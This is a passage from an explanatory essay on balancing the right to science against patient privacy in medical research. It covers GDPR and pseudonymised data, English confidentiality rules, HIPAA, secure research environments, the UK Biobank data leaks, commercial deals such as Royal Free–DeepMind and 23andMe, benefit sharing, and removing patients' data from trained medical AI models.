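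Molnár-Gábor wants courts and officials to use the right to science to fill such gaps more consistently. All 27 EU states have joined the covenant that protects this right, though the EU itself has not. She reasons that human rights depend on one another, so nobody should interpret one right in a way that blocks another. If a regulator read the duty to use no more data than necessary so strictly that a team could not include enough patients with a rare disease, her approach would require the regulator to consider how that reading affected those patients' right to science. She also thinks technical and organisational measures can help keep data processing proportionate, so better security could justify a use that would otherwise be excessive.

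This is most persuasive where the GDPR uses open terms such as "necessary" or "disproportionate effort", which somebody has to interpret anyway. It helps less where the GDPR calls for a specific national law that the country has not passed, because a generous interpretation cannot create the missing safeguards. Her starting point also protects patients, because it rules out reading the right to science so broadly that privacy becomes meaningless, just as it rules out reading privacy in a way that blocks science.

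### Whether coded records are personal data

These rules apply only to personal data. If the cancer team receives records with codes instead of names, and only the hospital has the key, one could argue that the team holds no personal data. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument in *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in a dispute about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its handling of the bank. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the Board could match to people. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the Supervisor's decision.

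The Court of Justice made two points that matter for medical research. First, pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Second, the Board's duty to inform people about recipients depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

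Under the judgment, the hospital in the cancer study would keep full responsibility. It has the key, so the records remain personal data for the hospital, and it has to tell patients who may receive them. It is less certain whether the records are personal data for the team. If the team could use them only in a secure environment, with no other data to match against them, it might have no realistic way to identify anyone. If it received a file of birth dates and rare diagnoses on its own computers, it probably would have a way. Two teams with identical files could therefore have different duties.

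If the records are not personal data for the team using them, that team would have no GDPR duties towards the patients, even though a leak could give the same records to someone able to identify them. The European Health Data Space partly addresses this risk by forbidding users to attempt re-identification and restricting what data they can take out.

The Commission tried to write a similar approach into the GDPR in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that it proposed on 19 November 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing called the proposed definition of personal data "holder-relative", because data would fall outside the GDPR for a holder that could not reasonably identify anyone from it. Another firm, William Fry, noted that the package would also give the GDPR its first express definition of scientific research.

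Member states had doubts about both definitions, and a draft that circulated in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, omitted them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A Council draft dealt with research in an introductory recital instead. The recital listed signs of genuine research, such as a systematic method, and included research by companies as well as universities. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

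EU governments settled their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site that scores politicians on privacy. Until then, the GDPR's wording stays the same and the Court's judgment governs how to read it.

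### Confidentiality and its exceptions in England

An English hospital has to comply with both the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU and the older duty of confidentiality. Complying with one does not satisfy the other, so a hospital with a valid data protection basis for a study can still breach confidentiality by sharing its patients' records.

Researchers who cannot get consent usually apply under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which covers England and Wales. The section allows the use of confidential patient information for medical purposes, including research, without breach of confidence. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications after taking advice from an independent group that includes lay members. Applicants must show that the study serves patients or the public, and that neither asking for consent nor using anonymous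 data would be practicable.

The cancer team would have a reasonable case, since it wants a million records and many of the patients have died. But approval would only allow the hospital to share the records, whereas a permit under the European scheme would require it to. The national opt-out would normally still apply.

From March 2020, the health secretary used regulations on the control of patient information to issue what are usually called COPI notices. These required NHS bodies, family doctors and local councils to share confidential information for work on COVID-19, and the national opt-out did not apply. The last general notices expired in mid-2022. But data collections set up for an emergency can outlast it, as a later dispute over an AI model called Foresight showed.

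Dove cites the notices to argue that the right to science could strengthen the case for disclosure in an emergency. The right cannot override confidentiality by itself, because Parliament has not made the covenant part of domestic law. Dove found no earlier use of the right for this purpose and tested the idea on hypothetical cases, so it remains a proposal to the courts.

His limit to emergencies is sensible, because little of the duty of confidentiality would remain if the public interest justified disclosure for every worthwhile study. But it also means that the right to science adds little for patient records, since ministers can issue notices in an emergency and researchers can apply under section 251 at other times. The argument matters more for confidential information that section 251 does not cover, such as what an employer or a school knows about someone. For example, if researchers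 needed school attendance records to trace an outbreak and the school could not get consent, it might have no other legal way to share them.

### The American rules

In the United States, protection depends heavily on who holds the data. The Privacy Rule, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and companies that handle data for them. It generally does not cover patient websites such as PatientsLikeMe.

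A hospital can give researchers identifiable records if each patient signs an authorisation. A review board can waive that requirement if the risk to privacy is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Without an authorisation or a waiver, the hospital can still release a "limited data set" if the researchers sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This data set leaves out names but can keep dates and postcodes.

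The rule no longer applies to records once the hospital has de-identified them. The hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The 18 include every date more exact than a year, so the cancer team would probably prefer the limited data set.

HIPAA lets hospitals share data with researchers but does not require them to, and it gives patients no national opt-out from research. The larger difference from the European scheme is that an American company can sell de-identified records or use them for marketing without breaking the Privacy Rule, though a contract or state law may stop it. The European ban on marketing covers pseudonymised records throughout. The American approach depends on de-identification working, and the evidence from X-rays and dated histories gives reasons to doubt that it does.

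### Inside a secure research environment

The European scheme depends on researchers working inside a controlled system. Many British data holders describe such systems in terms of the Five Safes, which are safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Someone approves the study, checks and trains the researchers, removes names from the records, secures the computers and inspects anything the researchers want to take out.

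A researcher usually logs in from her own office and sees the data on a screen, while the files stay on a remote computer. She can run an analysis but cannot email the data or copy them to a memory stick. When she wants a table for a paper, she asks for its release, and a staff member or a program checks it first.

Besides looking for names, checkers have to compare each new table with those already released, because two tables can together reveal information about one patient. Suppose no table may show a group of fewer than ten patients. One table shows 12 patients with a rare cancer in a district, and another shows 11 such patients under the age of 90. Both tables follow the rule, but subtracting one number from the other shows that exactly one person aged 90 or over in that district has the cancer, and a neighbour may know who that is.

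Trained models are a bigger problem because a checker cannot read millions of parameters to see whether they contain a patient's data. Drakvik and colleagues report that procedures for exporting AI models from secure environments remain underdeveloped. A team may need to test a model for memorised data before exporting it, which takes far longer than checking a table.

Some systems keep researchers even further from the records. OpenSAFELY, which English researchers built in 2020 to study COVID-19, gives its users invented data to write their programs on. It then runs the programs on the real records, which the users never see, and publishes a log of what it ran. This would suit the cancer team once it knew what to look for, but it would be more frustrating at the start, when the team might need to look at unusual histories to understand them.

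### How UK Biobank lost control of its data

UK Biobank is an example of an organisation with only some of these protections. The charity holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British people who agreed to take part. When it opened to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded coded data to their own computers and signed an agreement to protect the files and delete them when the project ended. This was normal at the time, but it meant UK Biobank relied on every team to keep the data safe.

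In March 2026, The Guardian reported that UK Biobank volunteers' data had appeared online dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people.

In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, UK Biobank's chief executive gave volunteers a more reassuring account. He explained that researchers had accidentally put the data online while sharing their computer code, and wrote that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". In both accounts the data got out, and they differ mainly on how much that matters. The absence of known cases is some reassurance, but dated diagnoses can single a person out, and someone who recognised a colleague in the file would have no reason to report it.

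By then, UK Biobank had moved most research to a secure platform, which it introduced in 2020 and made the default in 2024. Rules and technical controls were meant to stop researchers from downloading volunteers' records, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained only results.

On 14 April 2026, an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's online marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer volunteers' individual records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers.

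In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's account of three cases. In one, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login to export the data. In another, a temporary employee did much the same through a registered researcher's account. The third involved two hospitals with an approved project. UK Biobank banned the researchers and institutions involved, and Alibaba removed the listings.

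The committee believes that nobody bought the data, but it acknowledges that it could confirm little and that its description was "heavily reliant on assurances/accounts from the institutions" where the leaks began. A monitoring firm working for UK Biobank also obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public statistics, but the fifth appeared to involve volunteers' pseudonymised records. Since the firm could obtain it, others might have done so too.

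The committee took advice from an outside risk expert but was not fully independent, because its members already sat on UK Biobank's committees. In a covering letter, the chair assured volunteers that researchers receive nothing that could identify a person even indirectly. In its report, however, the committee complained of a "lack of hard evidence" about the risk of re-identification and recommended new research into it. The assurance therefore went further than the evidence supported, though UK Biobank could fairly have told volunteers that it considered the risk low.

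UK Biobank closed the platform, and Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported on 23 April that researchers had lost access. The committee decided that the platform should stay closed until every file leaving it would be checked, at first by hand. An automatic system was due in early 2027, although Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* had given the end of 2026 as the expected date. Teams with no part in the leak could not continue their work on the platform, so the missing safeguard harmed research as well as privacy.

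The committee expects output checks to make a repeat impossible. The checks should stop anyone from exporting half a million records as a supposed table of results, which is why the European scheme requires them. But they would not have stopped an unregistered person from reading the records on a screen with a borrowed login, which closer monitoring of accounts might catch. In April, an outsider gave the warning, even though UK Biobank was already paying a company to watch the internet for its data.

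The volunteers' consent did not protect them from any of this, which supports Vayena and Tasioulas's doubt that consent guards patients against harm. But their alternative requires someone to enforce the rules wherever the data go, and UK Biobank's strongest sanction against a hospital in another country was to cut off its access. The files that researchers downloaded before 2024 are even harder to control. The committee wants teams with finished projects to confirm that they have deleted their copies and plans to audit some of those teams, but auditors cannot find copies that nobody has mentioned.

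## Companies, ownership and a fair share of the benefit

The people who offered UK Biobank's data on Xianyu had no right to sell it, but hospitals and companies also make money from health data lawfully. The right to science can justify some of this business. But because that right entitles everyone to share in the benefits of science, it cannot justify using patients' records in ways that enrich only those who hold them.

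Suppose two companies ask for the hospital group's million records. One wants to develop a blood test for early pancreatic cancer and sell it at a profit. The other wants to predict where heartburn tablets will sell best and keep the results to itself. The first company can appeal to the right to science even though its shareholders would gain, because patients would get a test that doesn't exist now, but the second can't, because nobody else would learn anything or become healthier. The first company's case would be much weaker if it priced the test so high that most patients couldn't afford it.

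Vayena and Tasioulas want the community to share the benefits of research fairly, but they don't say how large a fair share is. European law left a similar gap. In *A critique of the regulation of data science in healthcare research*, Rumbold and Pierscionek (2017) found it unclear whether the GDPR's research exception excluded all commercial projects or only those with no arrangement for sharing benefits.

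### Who owns a medical record

In English law, nobody owns the information in a medical record. Rumbold and Pierscionek add that a 2013 review of how the NHS handles information confirmed that patients do not own their NHS data.

The law does protect collections of data, however. *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 laws and treaties that apply in Europe. Copyright can cover a dataset. A separate EU right covers even an unoriginal database if someone has invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting its contents. Trade secrecy covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company may therefore have exclusive rights over a collection that includes a patient's blood results, even though the patient does not own those results.

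Trade secrecy can obstruct researchers more than a patent does. A patent holder must disclose the invention and loses the monopoly after a fixed period, usually 20 years, whereas a company can keep a dataset secret indefinitely. *Towards a Paradigm Shift in Governing Data Access and Related Intellectual Property* (Andanda, 2019) concluded that the law had not yet developed suitable principles for access to big data.

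Suppose a company holds the only large collection of blood samples taken before people developed pancreatic cancer. If it can refuse access to everyone else, no other team can check its results, and patients have to wait for whatever the company decides to develop. Both sides of a dispute over such a collection can appeal to Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects both everyone's share in the benefits of science and authors' interests in their work.

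Vayena and Tasioulas argue that strict control of this kind gives too much weight to the authors' clause and can make the other "impossible or unduly burdensome to exercise". As with privacy, they doubt that the company's interest in control creates a duty if protecting that interest would badly damage other people's rights. In their 2015 paper, they hoped the right to science could help roll back the expansion of intellectual property.

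The company can reply that it would never have collected the samples without the prospect of exclusive use. This is often true, and it is a good argument for a head start of a few years, but a much weaker one for permanent secrecy, which would keep blocking other researchers long after the company had recovered its costs.

The conflict inside Article 15 is also smaller than it looks, because a company is not an author in the covenant's sense. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said in its General Comment 17 of 2005 that only human creators have the authors' right. A company's intellectual property is an ordinary legal entitlement, which a legislature can limit more freely. For example, van Kessel and colleagues report that the European Health Data Space requires data holders to make 17 categories of data available even where intellectual property rights protect the data.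 But they blur the distinction between the two kinds of right when they attribute the authors' right in Article 15 to holders of intellectual property in general.

Other scholars reach a similar view of access by looking at what states do. *The Right to Benefit from Science and Its Implications for Genomic Data* divides the right into access to scientific knowledge and access to its applications, and argues that states and international organisations increasingly act on the right to access knowledge.

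### What companies owe

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should avoid infringing human rights, check whether its business might do so, and help to put right any harm it causes. The principles cover the rights in both covenants, including the rights to science and privacy. Vayena and Tasioulas describe the principles as "soft law", meaning that they shape expectations but no court can enforce them.

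A company's duty to guard patients' data is easy to justify, because leaving files unprotected exposes patients to harm even in a country with no privacy law. Vayena and Tasioulas think the company's responsibility also extends to sharing data, because obstacles that slow science can prevent people from enjoying its benefits.

But under the Guiding Principles, companies are mostly responsible for not making things worse, and a company that keeps its own data to itself may leave other people no worse off than if it had never collected any. The argument is stronger when a company takes away access that others would have had. If it bought exclusive use of a public hospital's records, for example, it would shut out every university team that could otherwise have applied. A general duty to share has to rest more on Vayena and Tasioulas's moral argument than on the Guiding Principles.

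Companies tend to treat sharing health data as optional. In November 2026, Helix, an American precision medicine company, announced that it would offer its linked clinical and genetic data to "a select group" of academic researchers (Helix, 2026). By contrast, the American government's All of Us programme was set up for scientists to use. In June, it made data from more than 747,000 participants available, including over 535,000 whole genomes (NIH, 2026). Helix's offer is useful to the researchers it selects, but a company obliged to provide access would have to give other researchers a fair way to apply.

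### Courts and the sale of prescription data

*How Should Health Data Be Used?* (2016) compares two court cases about companies that traded in prescription data. In the English case, Source Informatics wanted to pay doctors and pharmacists for details of what doctors prescribed, without patients' names, and sell the results to drug companies. The Department of Health advised that this would breach patients' confidence, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 1999. It held that patients had no property rights in the information, and that a pharmacist who passed it on anonymously would not be acting unfairly towards them, even though everyone except the patient would be paid.

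The American case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), concerned records that named doctors and showed what each one prescribed. Drug companies bought these records so that their sales staff could tailor their pitches. Vermont banned pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them in marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law, six to three, because it restricted speech based on its content and speaker.

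Vermont had still allowed others, including researchers, to use the same records. The majority counted this against the state and suggested that a law against nearly all disclosure would have been easier to defend. This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants the law to favour research over marketing, as the right to science would recommend. But the case was about doctors' privacy, so it does not settle how far a state can restrict the sale of information that identifies patients.

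In both cases, the judges considered whether the sale harmed someone's privacy or whether restricting it harmed the seller's freedom of speech. Neither court had to decide whether the patients whose prescriptions made the data valuable should get anything in return.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free NHS trust, which runs three London hospitals, agreed to share patient records with Google. Google's AI company DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to warn doctors when patients showed signs of acute kidney injury. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people that October and then sent a live feed of new data.

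The records went back five years and covered admissions, discharges, test results and some of the notes staff had typed. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) points out that the records included information unrelated to kidney injury, such as treatment for broken bones. The trust did not tell patients, ask for their consent or apply for approval under section 251.

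The trust and DeepMind argued instead that Streams was part of patients' "direct care". A surgeon can pass a patient's notes to a nurse for direct care without asking, because the patient would expect it. Powles and Hodson accept this argument for patients whom doctors were monitoring for kidney injury. But the trust estimated that the condition affected about one in six inpatients, and the transfer included people who had left the hospital years earlier or died. Powles and Hodson argue that if the chance of a future kidney injury were enough, DeepMind could have held the records of every NHS patient.

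The contract also let Google build tools for far more than kidneys, "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not rule out AI, although Streams itself used a standard NHS formula. DeepMind obtained ethical approval for a separate machine-learning project but did not pursue it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated and found in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* adds that the trust had not shown why it needed 1.6 million records to test the app's safety. Google later gave evidence that the tests had used the data of only 200 to 300 patients. If that is right, the size of the transfer is even harder to justify.

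The ICO did not fine the trust but asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The lawyers who carried out the audit decided that the testing did count as direct care, but the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, rejected that view. DeepMind (2017) stressed that the trust had stayed in control of the data, but admitted to having "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". According to Royal Free London, the ICO had no outstanding concerns by July 2019.

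A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people and lost. The form of his claim required each of them to have a realistic case, even someone whose record showed only a trivial visit they had already made public. The Court of Appeal stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients could win, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a small loss of privacy.

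A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the main failings would have been the same if the hospital had tested the app alone, so Google's involvement was not itself the legal fault. But its involvement does affect whether the deal was fair. Powles and Hodson found nothing in the original agreement about what either side would give in return for the other's contribution, and a later memorandum listed "reputational gain" among the trust's reasons for working with DeepMind. Patients did get an app, which doctors began to use in February 2017, but the trust stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019.

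### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe's customers, unlike the Royal Free's patients, chose to give the company their data, posting saliva samples and paying to learn about their ancestry and health risks. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, under pressure from lawsuits over a 2023 breach in which hackers reached the data of about 7 million people. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, it then had about 13 million customers, more than 80% of whom had agreed to medical research.

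Since 2007, the company had warned in every version of its privacy statement that it might sell personal information along with the business. Customers had to tick a box to accept the statement but did not have to open it. Elsewhere on the website, the company repeatedly assured them that they controlled their genetic data.

Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction for 23andMe with a $256 million bid. The court then allowed another round, which TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. TTAM is a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the business. It promised to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time, and share no personal data with insurers.

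More than 30 states at first objected to the sale of 23andMe. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports their argument that genetic information is unlike the property usually sold in a bankruptcy. The court's privacy ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before the transfer. His second choice was to let the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. His third and weakest option was to tell customers about the sale and remind them that they could delete their data.

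The judge approved the sale of 23andMe in June 2025 and, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*, found that customers' express consent was not needed. A higher court refused to stop the sale while California appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*.

Customers therefore had a right to leave, but no say in who bought the company. About 1.9 million deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing in June, or roughly one in eight if the 13 million figure excludes them. The others may have been content with the new owner or may not have read the emails.

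The structure of the sale also exposed a weakness in state laws that require consent before a company transfers genetic data. 23andMe moved the data to a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to TTAM. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that if TTAM had taken over the original company, those laws would not have applied, because the data would not have moved. Customers might reasonably care more about who controls their genetic data than about which company formally holds it.

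In October 2026 the old company, now called Chrome Holding Co., agreed to pay $6 million to settle California's claims over the 2023 breach, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). The settlement needs a court's approval. Customers can still ask for their data to be deleted.

### Ways to return the value

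TTAM paid $305 million for the whole 23andMe business, or about $23 per customer. Payments to individuals would usually be small, so most benefit-sharing schemes return something to a hospital, a country or patients in general.

- **Fees.** The user pays for access. Under the European Health Data Space, fees must reflect the cost of providing the data, so a hospital can recover its expenses but cannot claim a share of a valuable discovery.
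- **Shared revenue.** Iceland's licence for deCODE's national database required the company to pay 70 million krónur a year, plus 6% of the database's profits up to another 70 million. The company never built the database, so there were no profits to share.
- **Cheaper access.** In 1998, the drug company Roche promised Icelanders free supplies of any medicine that came from its joint research with deCODE. Such a promise is worth something only if the research produces a medicine that people need.
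- **Open results.** Google's AlphaGenome Atlas predicts the effects of 9 billion single-letter changes in human DNA. It is free for academics, while companies will get access through Google's cloud business, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*. Open results help other researchers first, and patients only if someone develops them further.
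- **Data cooperatives.** Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide which studies can use their data and help to govern the organisation. It puts any surplus back into its work instead of paying members. A cooperative gives people more control than the other schemes do, but it includes only those who join, so its data may suffer from consent bias.

The hospital group could use several of these at once. Suppose the company with the cancer test eventually sells 200,000 tests a year at £200 each, including 20,000 to the group. A one-off fee of £1 per record would bring in £1 million. A 2% royalty would bring in £800,000 every year, and a 25% discount would save the group £1 million a year. But if the test failed, as many do, the group would receive only the fee.

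The discount fits the right to science best, because it gives people the benefit of the research itself. Money helps patients only if the hospital spends it well. Money also gives a hospital a reason to approve whichever project pays most, so the people who judge requests for data should not also negotiate the price.

### What the public will accept

People often support research but dislike the sale of their records. Rumbold and Pierscionek cite a British report in which 60% of the public felt some responsibility to take part in medical research, but also suggest that selling patients' data to companies might be immoral. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks about commercial use.

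*The One-Way Mirror*, an Ipsos MORI study for the Wellcome Trust published in 2016, surveyed 2,017 British adults. Of these, 54% supported access to their health data by commercial organisations doing health research, and 26% opposed it. When asked to choose between companies having access and society losing the benefits of the research, 61% preferred access and 25% preferred to go without the research. But 17% would not let companies have their data under any circumstances. Participants in the project's workshops wanted a clear public benefit and objected most to the use of data for insurance and marketing.

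These answers are ten years old and concern companies in general. More recent behaviour suggests that which company is involved matters a great deal. The 2026 rise in English opt-outs came amid publicity about Palantir, and 23andMe's customers deleted their accounts when they did not know who would own the data. Some of those customers were probably also reacting to the earlier breach.

### When data leave poorer countries

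The question of who benefits is harder when the patients live in one country and the company is in another. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) warns of "digital colonialism", in which richer countries take data from poorer ones and test products there that mainly serve patients in the richer countries. A government might therefore withhold its data from a collection that would bring it little benefit. But tools developed without a population's data may work badly for that population.

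Turning health data into a treatment requires development, trials and manufacturing, which a country without a large drug industry may be unable to do alone. Companies can cite this as a good reason to let them use the data and earn a return on their work, but it does not explain why the country that supplied the data should be the last to get the treatment.

Indonesia made that complaint about bird flu in 2007, when it stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, the organization's member states agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive samples have to choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving that share at affordable prices.

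The system covers viruses rather than medical records, and no flu pandemic has tested it yet. It also works partly because companies need new samples every time the virus changes. A country that has already handed over a copy of its patients' records has much less to bargain with, so countries need to agree on prices and access before they share the data.

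## Training medical AI on patient records

An ordinary study of health records produces a finding that people can read, such as a list of blood results that often precede pancreatic cancer. Training a model instead produces a file of numbers used to make predictions from a patient's record. The file can still exist after permission for the study ends, and other people can adapt it for purposes nobody originally intended. It may also retain information about patients in the training data, and removing that information is difficult.

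Suppose the cancer team decides to train such a model on the hospital group's million records.

### From the records to the clinic

The team has to choose which patients, and which parts of their records, to include in the training data. The right to science favours including a broad range, because a model often does badly on kinds of patients it wasn't trained on. The right to privacy favours using the least data that will answer the team's question, but this is only a useful limit if the question is specific. If the model predicts only pancreatic cancer, the hospital can ask why the team wants psychiatric notes. If it predicts whatever will happen to a patient next, every entry is relevant, so a rule against taking more than necessary excludes almost nothing.

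Consent has a similar problem. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki requires consent for the "foreseeable secondary use" of identifiable data (Armoundas and Loscalzo, 2026, *Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence safeguard*). It makes an exception when consent is impracticable. A patient can foresee that someone will study cancer, but she can hardly foresee every use of a general model. A hospital that relied on her consent should therefore at least tell her which uses it has ruled out.

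The right to science depends partly on who can afford to train models. A university may have a right to apply for patient records but lack computers powerful enough to use them. Privacy depends on engineering choices that patients never see, such as how far the team limits the model's memorisation of their records. The team should also log whose records went into each version of the model, because otherwise nobody can act when a patient later withdraws.

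Testing requires patients whose records the model was not trained on, preferably from another hospital, so it involves people beyond the original million, though usually far fewer than training does. The right to science requires results that outsiders can check. Van Kessel and colleagues (2026) describe one cautious method, a "silent trial", in which the model makes predictions in a working hospital without affecting anyone's care. This protects patients from bad advice, but the team would need to decide in advance what to do if the model flagged a cancer that the doctors had missed.

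The two rights are hardest to reconcile when the team wants to release the model. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that new knowledge should leave a secure environment but the model should stay inside. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain COVID-19 patients, a result that doctors could read and challenge. The cancer team could follow this advice if the warning sign were three blood results that drift together. If it consisted of thousands of weak signals, nobody could write it down, and patients could benefit only through the model. The team might then keep the model inside the secure environment and let hospitals send it queries, provided the system was reliable enough for daily care.

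The rules that governed a model's training data may also not apply to the model once it is released. The European Health Data Space forbids using data obtained under a permit to raise insurance premiums. It is less clear whether that ban would apply if the model contained no personal data and a buyer later adapted it to price insurance. The hospital could write the same ban into the model's licence, but it would then have to discover any breach and enforce the licence in court.

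Once doctors use the model, their patients have a claim under the right to science to benefit from it on equal terms. The model may also compromise a patient's privacy by inferring a drinking problem from entries she thought harmless. The hospital has to keep checking the predictions against patients' outcomes, since treatments and populations change. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance that lets makers of AI devices plan some updates in advance and make them without a new review each time. A patient may therefore be treated with the help of one version of a model while supplying data for the next, which blurs the line between care and secondary use of data.

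### Taking one person out of a trained model

Removing a patient's result from an average is easy. If 100 patients have an average test result of 50 and the one who withdraws had a result of 99, the average for the other 99 is about 49.5. Removing a patient's record from a neural network is harder because the network does not store each person's contribution separately. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so one record can slightly affect every later step.

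Developers can completely remove an individual's influence from a model such as Foresight by deleting that person's record and retraining the model from scratch, but retraining a large model for each withdrawal is far too expensive. ZME Science therefore overstated the problem when it reported that nobody can remove an individual's record after training.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation but is still exact. The developers divide the patients into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine the models' predictions. When a patient withdraws, they retrain only the model for that patient's group.

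The method works less well for a whole country. Opt-outs in England recently rose by about 60,000 in four months, or roughly 500 a day. If developers split 57 million people into 1,000 groups, 500 random withdrawals would affect about 39% of the groups. Each group would have 57,000 people and, at a rate of one in 10,000, only about six new cases of pancreatic cancer a year. Smaller groups would make each withdrawal easier to process but would make the model worse at rare diseases.

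Other methods estimate how the model would have turned out without the patient and adjust it directly. For a model that training has brought to its lowest average error, the estimate is:

change in the model's settings ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

- **n** is the number of patients in the training data.
- **g** is the gradient of the error on her record. It gives the direction in which a change of settings would raise that error fastest.
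- **H** is a matrix that describes how steeply the average error rises as the settings move away from their present values. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, makes the correction larger where few other patients hold the settings in place.

For an ordinary patient among a million, the correction is tiny. For someone with a very rare disease it can be large, because the model had few similar records to learn from. The formula is hard to apply to big networks. A model with a billion settings has an H with a billion billion entries, so developers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training stopped exactly at the lowest error, which it rarely does.

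A successful removal should leave a model that nobody could distinguish from one that had never included the patient. Researchers often state this in the same form as differential privacy:

Pr[adjusted model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

Here S is any set of possible models, and the inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. A model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 for each patient meets this standard for any one withdrawal without adjustment. If five patients withdraw and δ is zero, the limit weakens to ε = 5. So the best time to prepare for withdrawals is before training, though this would make the hospital's model less accurate.

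Methods that don't guarantee removal can seem more effective than they are. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested language models after developers had tried to remove certain text from them. With methods designed to preserve general performance, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run. These were not medical models, and newer methods may do better, but a hospital should test the version it will use.

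Removing a patient's record from a trained model can expose the patient who asked for the removal. In 2024, Bertran and colleagues showed that someone with copies of a simple model from before and after a deletion could often reconstruct the deleted record, because the difference between the two copies depends mainly on that patient's data.

Regulators can take the blunter step of making a company destroy its algorithms. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data that its app collected from children without their parents' permission. That makes sense when all the data was collected unlawfully, but deleting a useful cancer model because one patient withdrew her consent would harm everyone else who relied on it.

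A hospital could more realistically promise to train the next version of a model without a patient's records and retire the old version by a published date. This would give patients more than the European opt-out, which does not affect existing permits. The promise would be worth much less if the hospital had already released the model, because it could not recall other people's copies.

### Foresight and the pandemic records

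Foresight began as a smaller model, described in the paper *Foresight* (2022). The software turned doctors' notes into coded events and then forecast a patient's next disorders, drugs and procedures. The researchers trained it on hospital records, including those of two London NHS trusts, and five clinicians tested it on invented patients.

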